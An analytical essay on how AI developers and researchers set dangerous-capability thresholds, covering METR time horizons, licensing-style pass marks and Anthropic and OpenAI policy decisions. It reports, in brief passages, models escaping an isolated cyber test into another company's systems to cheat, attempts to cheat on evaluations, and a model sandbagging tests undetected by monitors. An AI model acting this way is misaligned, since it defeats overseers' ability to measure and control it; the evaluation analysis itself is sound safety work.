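P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50% success, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve gives 80%. Both horizons describe how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works.

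The two horizons can be far apart. In February 2026, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 14. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the horizons were roughly 4 minutes at 50% and 37 seconds at 80%, a ratio of about 6. A developer with an eight-hour threshold would judge Opus 4.6 well above it using the 50% horizon and far below it using the 80% horizon.

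Neither number is precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR corrected an error in its method in March, and that by April its 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways of fitting the data, most of them lowered the recent 50% horizons and many raised the 80% horizons, so part of the gap between them comes from the choice of method. METR (2026) reported in June that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how testers treat attempts to cheat.

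Even 80% reliability is a low standard for a long attack, since ten independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only about 11% of the time. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the February curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a task length of about nine seconds, which is mainly evidence that the curve is unreliable that far out.

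The same curve also suggests that simply multiplying success rates can mislead. If a ten-hour job were ten independent one-hour jobs, Opus 4.6 should complete it about 11% of the time, but the curve puts its success on a ten-hour task at slightly more than half. This may be partly because models can notice and repair their mistakes during a long task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR also chooses tasks that don't split neatly into independent pieces, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, multiplying the success rates of separate steps may greatly underestimate a model that can correct itself.

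METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, however, and models do less well when the work is messy. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's report on its own staff's use of AI agents, estimates that in October 2026 agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These results correspond to a 50% horizon of around three hours, far below what METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differ.

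In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. His criticism applies more to the extrapolations than to METR's measurements. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the same update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that they are becoming harder to measure.

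### When the attacker can pick the best attempt

People who want to test for the most a model can do have a good reply, which is that an attacker doesn't have to rely on an average attempt. If results are easy to check, the attacker can run the model many times and keep only what works.

In cybersecurity, it is often easy to check whether an attempt worked, and long chains of steps offer less protection than multiplying the steps' success rates would suggest. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, they exploited an unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges and moved from system to system until they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. At most of these steps, an intruder who fails can quickly try something else.

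Biology has an example too, though it involved experts. In August 2026, researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to CSIS, they synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. That success rate of about 5% was enough for a team that could test hundreds of candidates, even though it would look poor as an average. The team also needed specially trained models, software to filter the candidates, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. The same rate would be of little use to a novice who could make only one candidate and had no way to check it.

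So the mean is the right score only when the attacker can't tell which attempts are better, and the best attempt's score is right only when the attacker can reliably find that attempt. Most real attackers probably fall between these cases. Testers could directly measure how well such attackers choose by giving all eight answers to a person with the attacker's skills and equipment and scoring the one that person picks. They would have to let the person use AI, since a real attacker could.

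Even where the mean is the right score, a low mean may soon rise. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026, and that rate had doubled by October. If a project required success on three such tasks in a row, and the tasks were independent, its chance of success would have risen from about 1% to nearly 10% in those seven months. A developer that waits for reliable performance before preparing safeguards may have little time to build them.

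## The view that threshold scores should be fixed in advance, as licensing boards do

Many people think a developer should decide before a test how it will respond to the model's score, whether that score is the model's best attempt or its average. The developer would choose a threshold, publish it, and add stronger safeguards if the model reached it. Licensing boards, such as those in medicine, similarly choose a pass mark before they see a candidate's results.

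### The case for choosing the number first

A developer that has spent heavily on a model has reason to hope that a high score means nothing, and it can usually find an explanation, such as easy tasks, a generous grader or a weak human comparison group. Some of these explanations will be true, but people look for them mainly when a score is unwelcome. A developer that has committed to a threshold in advance can still dispute the result, but only by publicly breaking its own rule. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before collecting data for much the same reason.

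In one test of Mythos 5.1, a version of the model without safeguards ran influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy for its models and because the campaigns targeted simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic knew about the simulated people before it ran the test, so it could have decided then whether a high score would count.

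A published threshold score also lets outsiders compare companies. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High in cybersecurity, added safeguards, and started a programme to vet users who wanted fuller access. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the more capable model triggered no requirements under it, though the company may have taken precautions for other reasons. Anterola and colleagues point out that a shared threshold score would have flagged both models. They also worry that a company with a lenient or uncheckable threshold puts pressure on its rivals to relax theirs.

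*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that people need quantitative thresholds to know when a model is getting close to them. Its survey of company policies shows how much the wording varies. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on expected harm, which outsiders can hardly check. Magic, a smaller developer, uses figures. A model crosses its threshold if, for example, it makes finding unknown software flaws at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert, or gives a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An experiment could at least test whether a model meets these conditions. But they describe real-world events, so Magic would also need a threshold score on a test that stands in for them.

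The developer also has to fix the token budget, the number of attempts, the version of the model and the marking scheme in advance. If it committed only to a threshold score, it could keep that commitment and still hold the model's score below the threshold by choosing a small token budget.

### How a licensing board chooses a pass mark

*Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes the overall goal of licensing as protecting the public by ensuring that practitioners have at least a minimum level of competence. The board therefore needs to find the score that someone only just fit to practise would get.

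The best-known way to set a passing score in advance is the Angoff method, which the American testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971. The licensing board assembles a panel of practitioners, who agree on a description of a minimally competent candidate, such as a new nurse who is only just competent enough to work safely. Each panelist then estimates, for every exam question, how often such a candidate would answer it correctly.

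Suppose an exam has five questions, and a judge's estimates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. The judge's pass mark is their sum:

0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 3.5 out of 5

Adding the estimates works because a question that borderline candidates answer correctly 90% of the time earns them 0.9 marks on average. The total is the average score this judge would expect from borderline candidates. If a second judge's estimates add up to 3.1, the two judges' average is 3.3. The panel usually discusses the questions its members disagree on most, then estimates again. Judges are often poor at guessing how hard a question is, so many panels also look at real candidates' results before finishing. The panel then recommends a mark, and the board decides whether to adopt it.

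Another method starts from candidates' actual results. In the contrasting-groups method, people who know the candidates' work, such as their supervisors, sort them into those who are fit to practise and those who are not, without seeing their exam scores. The board then compares the scores of the two groups. Here are invented results for 100 trainees of each kind:

| Pass mark | Unfit trainees who would pass | Fit trainees who would fail |
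|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 4 |
| 65 | 11 | 11 |
| 70 | 5 | 22 |

A pass mark of 65 gives the fewest total errors, 22. But if the board thinks licensing an unfit person is three times as bad as turning away a fit one, the weighted totals are 64, 44 and 37, and it should choose 70. A developer with similar data on dangerous and harmless models would lower its threshold score instead, because missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one.

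The data can't show how much worse one error is than the other. Testing specialists accept this, and often say that boards set standards rather than find them. Margolis and colleagues count the role of judgement among the central issues in the subject. Bar exams show how far judgements can differ. The Uniform Bar Examination has a maximum score of 400, and each US jurisdiction that uses it chooses its own pass mark. Minnesota chose 260, New York 266 and Texas 270, although clients in Texas are unlikely to need better lawyers than clients in Minnesota. Someone who scored 265 in New York would fail there but could use the same score to apply for admission in Minnesota.

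This variation weakens any claim that a pass mark is correct, but the mark is still useful because candidates know it in advance, the board can document how it chose the number, and nobody can change it for individual candidates. Supporters of fixed thresholds want the same things for AI models. They think a somewhat arbitrary threshold that binds every developer is better than letting each developer judge its own model, even if the developer's reasoning is good.

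Boards are also separate from the candidates, and usually from the schools that trained them. Faculty at many professional schools think graduation should be enough to show competence. Critics reply that schools depend on tuition and so have a reason to keep weak students, which is why many practitioners and legislators want an independent exam. An AI developer that sets the threshold score for its own model has a similar conflict of interest, with more money at stake.

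Practitioners who set standards can use them to serve their own interests. Medieval guilds set entry rules largely to control their trades, and critics of modern licensing suspect some professions of keeping out competitors. Established AI companies could do something similar if they wrote a common threshold, for example by choosing tests that only a large company can afford to run.

### Where three AI threshold scores came from

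AI testers set their threshold scores by simpler procedures than licensing boards use. For each score, it helps to ask whose performance it reflects, why it was set at that level, and what a panel like a licensing board's would add.

Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 on its two long virology tasks is a round number, and people often choose round numbers for convenience. The figure alone doesn't show how much a person would have to know to reach it. To defend it, Anthropic would need to know how people of different skill levels, such as doctoral students, working virologists and specialists in the particular pathogen, score on the same tasks. A panel could instead imagine the least capable adviser who could still give significant help to someone with a basic technical background, and estimate how often that adviser would earn each point in the marking scheme. A threshold of 0.80 would miss dangerous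 models if the panel's estimates averaged 0.65, and would raise false alarms if they averaged 0.90.

The comparison score for the virology questions with images, 0.221, is the average score of human experts. But the CB-1 capability threshold is about whether a model helps someone with little training, and nobody has shown that such help begins when the model matches an average virologist. A weaker model might be enough, or the model might need to be much better than the average expert because a novice can't catch its mistakes. The low average may also reflect the question format, since some versions have several correct answers to select.

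Past results suggest that the expert average would be a poor threshold score on its own. According to Anterola and colleagues, GPT-4o scored about 30% on this question set in 2024, which was already above the experts but below OpenAI's High threshold for biology. They consider expert-level performance on these questions necessary for concern, but not enough by itself to trigger safeguards. A panel could look for a higher score that separates models with useful knowledge from models that would materially help an attacker. It could also decide whether some questions matter more than others, since an overall average counts them all equally.

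The third score, 41.3%, comes from Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a July 2025 risk report covering 18 models. It is the report's early-warning line, which it calls a "yellow line", for help with laboratory procedures. The lab took expert scores from the papers that introduced two tests. In one, experts found the critical mistake in a laboratory protocol 38.4% of the time. In the other, they answered 79.0% of multiple-choice questions about fixing protocols. The lab turned both into error rates and averaged them:

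(61.6% + 21.0%) / 2 = 41.3%

Because this is an error rate, a model gives cause for concern when it scores below the line. The average also lets a weakness on one test cancel a strength on the other. OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1% of the planted mistakes, more than the experts did, but answered only 64.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Its average error rate was therefore about 45%, which is above the line. Some licensing exams also let a strong section make up for a weak one, but a board that allows this should have decided that the two skills can substitute for each other. A model that can find the mistake that would make a novice's protocol fail may be dangerous even if it is mediocre at multiple-choice questions.

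The report's line for hazardous biological knowledge comes from a stranger mixture of sources: an expert score of 60.5%, an assumed expert score of 80% for predicting whether proteins are toxic, and a requirement that the model refuse at least 80% of harmful requests on each of two other tests. The 60.5% comes from only two experts, and Shanghai AI Lab describes the assumed 80% as preliminary. The lab again converts the expert scores to error rates and averages them with the refusal rates, which gives a line of 55%, where lower scores are worse.

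Refusals can hide ability in this calculation. If a model gets 88% on both knowledge tests, far above the two experts, and refuses 80% of harmful requests, its combined score is 46% and it triggers the warning. If further training makes it refuse all of them, the score rises to 56% and the warning disappears, though its knowledge hasn't changed. That may be acceptable for a service that keeps its refusals in place, but it is a bad way to judge a model whose files anyone can download and retrain.

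A standard-setting panel could have caught this problem by discussing which combinations of results were acceptable before anyone calculated an average. The lab doesn't claim to have done that work. It calls its lines a preliminary reference, asks that nobody rely on them without detailed study of how attacks might happen, and notes that it did little to elicit the models' full ability.

### Starting from expected harm

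A human baseline shows how a model compares with people, and a threshold for safeguards should depend on how much damage the model could do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is an attempt to start from the damage. For misuse of AI, Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm, which is the average harm per year over everything that might happen. For each kind of attack, it is:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

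Take ransomware attacks on large companies. The calculation assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a 50% chance of success, and $4 million of harm per success, which makes $100 billion. It then assumes that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these succeed:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

Repeating this for ten kinds of cyberattack gives additional harm of about $68 billion a year. The comparison figure is $1 billion, from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk, although that definition covers a single incident and the calculation adds up a year of mostly small ones. To get below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if anyone could use the model. An auditor could check this, and a company that claims to admit only trustworthy customers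 would have to show how many attackers get through.

The figures are very rough. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's 6 completions in 10 attempts on the simulated network, but multiplying estimated success rates for each stage of a similar attack gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion a year, an estimate of what cybercrime costs the world that has a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out any help AI gives defenders. They describe their inputs as illustrative guesses and warn against using them to make release decisions without independent validation.

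#### A provisional number for cyberattacks

Under the proposed cyber threshold, a developer would give a model a fixed number of attempts at the 32-step attack, with standard software and 100 million tokens for each attempt. The developer would add safeguards if the model's completion rate was distinguishable from zero. No model before 2026 had completed the attack, so a first completion marks a real change in ability.

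However, the statistical condition in this rule has no effect. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, and with the method Anterola and colleagues chose, a single success is always enough. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that completes the attack 2% of the time would trigger the rule about 18% of the time with 10 attempts and about 64% with 50. Fixing the number of attempts in advance prevents a developer from stopping at a convenient moment, but companies would all need to use the same number to share a common threshold.

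The formula for expected harm didn't produce this rule either. Most of the $68 billion comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and email fraud. By the same estimates, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion of harm a year, far above the $1 billion comparison point. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They proposed it in July 2026, after GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had completed the attack, so it is fixed in advance only for later models. They suggest further thresholds for more advanced abilities and name tests for them, but give a definite trigger only for the lowest threshold.

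#### No number for biology

In biology, the same method produces no threshold score, because researchers can't estimate any of the three quantities in the formula. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times to show how many people would try, how often they would succeed or how many people they would harm. In cybersecurity, researchers can at least use records of breaches and software flaws to catch a bad estimate.

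Anterola and colleagues instead describe what a future threshold would look like. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the pathogen, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading controls. Experts would estimate, as a range, how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage. A computer would then draw values from these ranges thousands of times to estimate how much the overall chance might increase. A model would cross the threshold if the increase exceeded a fixed ratio, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile of the results.

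They would count only improvements in acquisition, preparation and delivery, the stages where physical obstacles and the need for hands-on skill now stop most attackers. Current models already do well on tests of planning, and the worry is that this alone would put them over the threshold. But the restriction is hard to reconcile with the formula. If a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of completing the rest, the overall chance is 0.5%. A model that makes the planning certain to succeed raises it to 1%, which doubles the expected harm without making the difficult stages any easier. Ignoring that increase makes sense only if novices could already plan well enough without AI, or if doubling such a small chance isn't worth acting on.

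The experts' estimates don't exist yet in the form this method needs. An exercise by the research institute RAND compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, but it scored whole attack plans, not separate stages. Anthropic's trials cover more of the process, but other researchers can't repeat them.

#### A rate of progress for AI research

Automated AI research could make many dangers worse without directly causing any of them, so there is no particular attack whose harm one could estimate. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose measuring how fast models improve. A developer would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

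The rule comes from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's threshold refers to progress five times faster than in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to twice the expected rate, which the company explains as two years of progress in one. Doubling the rate for a year adds one extra year's worth of progress. A fivefold rate for three months adds four extra quarters' worth, which is the same amount. The two thresholds therefore match if "several months" means three, and Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to be consistent with them.

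The proposal measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The rate of progress is the difference between two models' scores divided by the time between their releases. The earlier trend has to come from a fixed period, because if it kept including recent models, progress could speed up year after year without ever looking unusual.

For example, Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16, which is well short of five times.

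That result shows how lenient the shared rule is. If Anthropic kept the same pace for a full year, it would gain about 27 points beyond the trend, compared with the 16 that a doubled rate would add. It could then meet its own threshold, provided AI was plausibly responsible, without triggering the shared one. The shared rule also doesn't distinguish acceleration caused by AI from acceleration caused by buying more computers. And it measures past progress, because a model's score reflects research that finished before that model could help.

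### How company policies score

An independent rating suggests that companies are still far from using fixed thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

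The rating's criteria on thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation. To score well in this area, a company should state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then turn that limit into pairs of measurable conditions, such that if a model reaches a certain score, its safeguards must reach a certain standard. The median score in this area was 17%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 39%, the lowest such figure of the rating's four areas. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept, often using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

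These scores describe what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. The scoring standard itself favours fixed thresholds, and it comes from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the raters. The rating is therefore good evidence that companies rarely set measurable limits in advance, but it doesn't show that they would be safer if they did. Anthropic has since moved further from the practice. Anterola and colleagues note that its April 2026 policy, unlike earlier versions, doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model had reached its biological thresholds.

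The law may also discourage precision. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The state can much more easily catch a violation by a company that writes a number into its policy than by a competitor that promises to act on "significant" risks. A common minimum would remove that disadvantage, but no authority can currently impose one.

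### What boards can observe

The comparison with licensing is weakest on how to choose the threshold score. A licensing board can study people who already do the job. It can survey nurses about their work, recruit judges who have supervised new nurses, and check years later whether those who barely passed receive more complaints. When judges on an Angoff panel imagine a minimally competent candidate, they draw on real people, including some who turned out not to be competent.

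Nobody can observe a population of AI models that caused catastrophes, so the contrasting-groups method, which needs a group of models known to be dangerous, isn't available. A panel of virologists could still go through Anthropic's tasks and estimate how a barely dangerous model would do, but none of them would have observed such a model. Their estimates might agree closely because they had all read the same papers.

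Supporters of fixed thresholds can reply that a developer that weighs all the evidence after a test has no catastrophes to learn from either, and also knows which conclusion would suit it. They can add that if nobody knows the right number, the cautious choice is to set a low one, publish the reasons, and make any changes before the next model's results come in. This is a good argument for deciding early who will act and on what evidence, but a much weaker one for trusting a particular number. Every new model may also exceed a threshold that is low enough to be cautious.

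Trials with people could supply part of what is missing. Researchers could give novices different models to help them attempt harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills as an attack. They could then sort the models by whether they made a real difference and look for the test score that best separates the two groups. This would be the contrasting-groups method, with harmless laboratory work substituted for the catastrophe. It would require many participants and several models. The group of models that help might also be nearly empty, since the mid-2025 models in the 153-person laboratory trial made no significant difference.

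## The view that scores should inform an overall judgement

Others think no single score should decide how dangerous a model is, however carefully the threshold was chosen. They think a developer should weigh test scores, the opinions of experts who have worked with the model, its own staff's experience and the state of its safeguards, then publish a reasoned judgement. The developer would have to explain itself if a score was high, but that score alone would not determine its judgement.

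### What a score leaves out

Every test replaces the real danger with something easier to measure. Predicting RNA measurements is very different from building a weapon, and Anthropic treats its RNA task as an early indicator that isn't conclusive on its own. Tests can also understate the danger. Anthropic warns that its biology tests may miss a general improvement that makes all biological research more productive.

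Tests also become saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores no longer distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. Anthropic didn't run its automated AI-research tests on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the highest human scores on many of them. A developer can keep a threshold score on a saturated test, but every new model will exceed it.

People who work with a model for days also notice things that no test was designed to measure. Experts and non-experts found that Mythos 5.1 kept returning to the same weapon design however they phrased the request, which its RNA scores could not have revealed. A second source of evidence is useful if a model can fake a low score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors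 noticing. Staff who use a model every day might notice that it is more capable than its scores suggest, though it could hold back with them too.

### Easy tests and hard tests

A model that fails an easy test is probably safe if the testers elicited its capabilities well. Success is much less informative, because many harmless models would succeed too.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. It has an easy test at which 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would succeed. If the model succeeds, the chance that it is dangerous becomes:

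(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.28

Now suppose the developer could also build a hard test, at which 70% of dangerous models and only 5% of harmless ones would succeed. If the two results are otherwise independent, the same calculation gives:

| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% |
| Fails the easy test | 3% |
| Succeeds at the easy test | 28% |
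| Succeeds at the easy test, fails the hard one | 11% |
| Succeeds at both | 85% |

A developer with only easy tests gets stuck in the third row. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announces its rewritten policy, calls this position in biology a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models pass most of its quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high. In such cases it has added safeguards as a precaution, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

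The obvious reply is that developers should build harder tests and agree in advance what the results would mean. For biology, researchers could give a large group of novices money, a secure laboratory and a few months to make a harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have the model and half would have only the internet. A large difference between the groups would be hard to explain away. Without an agreement beforehand, people tend to respond to each success by raising a new objection and making the test slightly harder, and the developer never reaches a result it has to act on.

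This is a good reply, but hard tests take time. In biology, Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Harder tests can be built more quickly in cybersecurity. When Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. It built a replacement from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The demand for harder tests is therefore reasonable in cybersecurity, but a developer in biology will often have to decide before the hard test is finished.

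### How Anthropic changed its policy

In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had crossed one and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. The decision was yes or no, but it didn't depend on a particular test score. Anthropic had stopped using prespecified tests in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Its stated reasons were that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

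Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The policy still describes capability thresholds in words. For each one, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to meet the industry list alone. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the danger remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

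Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the zone of ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards at the higher levels that one company would struggle to provide alone. Only the ambiguity is an argument for judgement over fixed thresholds. The other two concern what Anthropic can realistically promise, and somebody could accept that test results are ambiguous without accepting that the promises should be weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, argues that honesty about such constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

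The current version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It was the fourth revision in under five months, and three of the four reworded a capability threshold. The July revision concerned AI research. If a chip shortage halved the pace of progress while AI tools doubled it, leaving the overall pace unchanged, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace may continue. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

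### Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons

A model crosses CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can replace the world-leading specialist a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic's policy describes a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes, a pool of perhaps a few hundred such specialists, and a weapon that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

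The automated tests gave no reason to think Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold. It exceeded the lower threshold score on the RNA task and the threshold score on a second task from Dyno Therapeutics. The second task involves a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The model had to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of the virus's shell protein would still assemble properly. Anthropic set the threshold score at the performance of an unadjusted version of ESM-2, a specialised protein model, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded it by reasoning alone.

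Anthropic nevertheless judged the model to be below CB-2, mainly because of what people found when they worked with it. Experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4. These ratings bear more directly on CB-2 than the automated tests do, because the threshold is about replacing a world-leading expert.

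Anthropic also named four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying. The model rarely produces original ideas, and it builds on the user's framing instead of challenging it. It sometimes misreports what published studies found, although it almost never invents a citation. It also writes laboratory plans that ignore stated limits on space and staff. Better prompts and software reduce some of these problems, but the model still lacks original ideas.

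Naming the weaknesses lets outsiders check whether the next model still has them. Anthropic carried over the first two from its decision on Mythos 5, an earlier model, so its judgement is more than an impression. But it added the other two after examining Mythos 5.1, and a developer that looks for another weakness in a model can nearly always find one. The list would constrain Anthropic more if the company also stated what it would conclude about a model without these weaknesses.

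One of Anthropic's own exercises suggests the opposite. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which helped run the exercise, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agrees.

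That is evidence of a model substituting for specialists. It doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-2, because the experts were not described as world leaders, there were only five teams, and writing a defensive plan is much easier than building a working weapon. But Anthropic's conclusions cite the exercise only as further evidence that the model lacks original ideas. A developer that asks people to trust its overall judgement should explain how much weight it gave to results that don't support its conclusion.

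#### How many experts are enough

Outside reviewers of the system card think fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of these assessments. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons, and one of them gave it a zero.

Small panels can easily miss a minority opinion. Suppose one qualified expert in five would rate the model as equal to a world-leading specialist. The chance that a panel of eight includes none of them is:

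0.8^8 ≈ 0.17

With 14 experts, the chance falls below 5%. Adding six experts would be a cheap improvement for a company of Anthropic's size, although people with the right knowledge and security clearance may be scarce.

More experts won't help if most of them don't know how to get good work out of the model. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help from a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with long experience of language models. A zero may reflect the expert's prompts more than the model's ability, and an attacker who is good at prompting would get more help than the median rating suggests. The highest ratings therefore deserve attention, even when they are a minority.

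### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 also depended on wording that was only three months old. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors. Since version 3.3 of the policy took effect on 26 May, the threshold has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The only reason the changelog gives is that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

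The change has some merit. A well-funded team of scientists would get significant help from almost any good research assistant, so the old wording might have flagged every capable model. If a shortage of world-class specialists is what stops such teams, it makes sense to ask whether a model can replace one. Experts can also rate that more consistently than whether help is "significant".

The critics object that the new wording leaves out other routes to the same weapon. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that it covers only substitution for scarce expertise, "to the exclusion of other methods". For example, a model might let ordinary scientists test ten times as many designs, or speed up a programme that already employs a specialist. Such a model could make a novel weapon more likely without meeting the new wording.

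This objection has some force. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts in its August Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors, but maintains that they don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. The timing was also unfortunate, since the new wording took effect two days before Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, by which time it had presumably seen many of that model's results. Nothing shows that the results prompted the change, but Anthropic would have avoided that suspicion if it had fixed its thresholds before testing.

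Crossing CB-2 would have had limited consequences anyway. For models that cross it, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. It had already extended the protections for Mythos 5.1 as a precaution. Crossing the threshold makes a larger difference to Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, enough to make theft by a well-resourced attacker unlikely. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations on its own. Under the 2025 policy, crossing a threshold would have blocked the release until the required safeguards were in place, so the threshold's exact wording would have mattered far more.

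### Astra and the Critical threshold

The judgement of Astra went the other way. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that the model met its Critical cyber threshold, and in September it found that the model did. The threshold has two conditions, and a model need only meet one. The first concerns exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. The second is being able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

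OpenAI combined test scores with expert-led assessments. On the replacement for ExploitBench, Astra took control of the target far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led work, it built an attack on a well-defended browser that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

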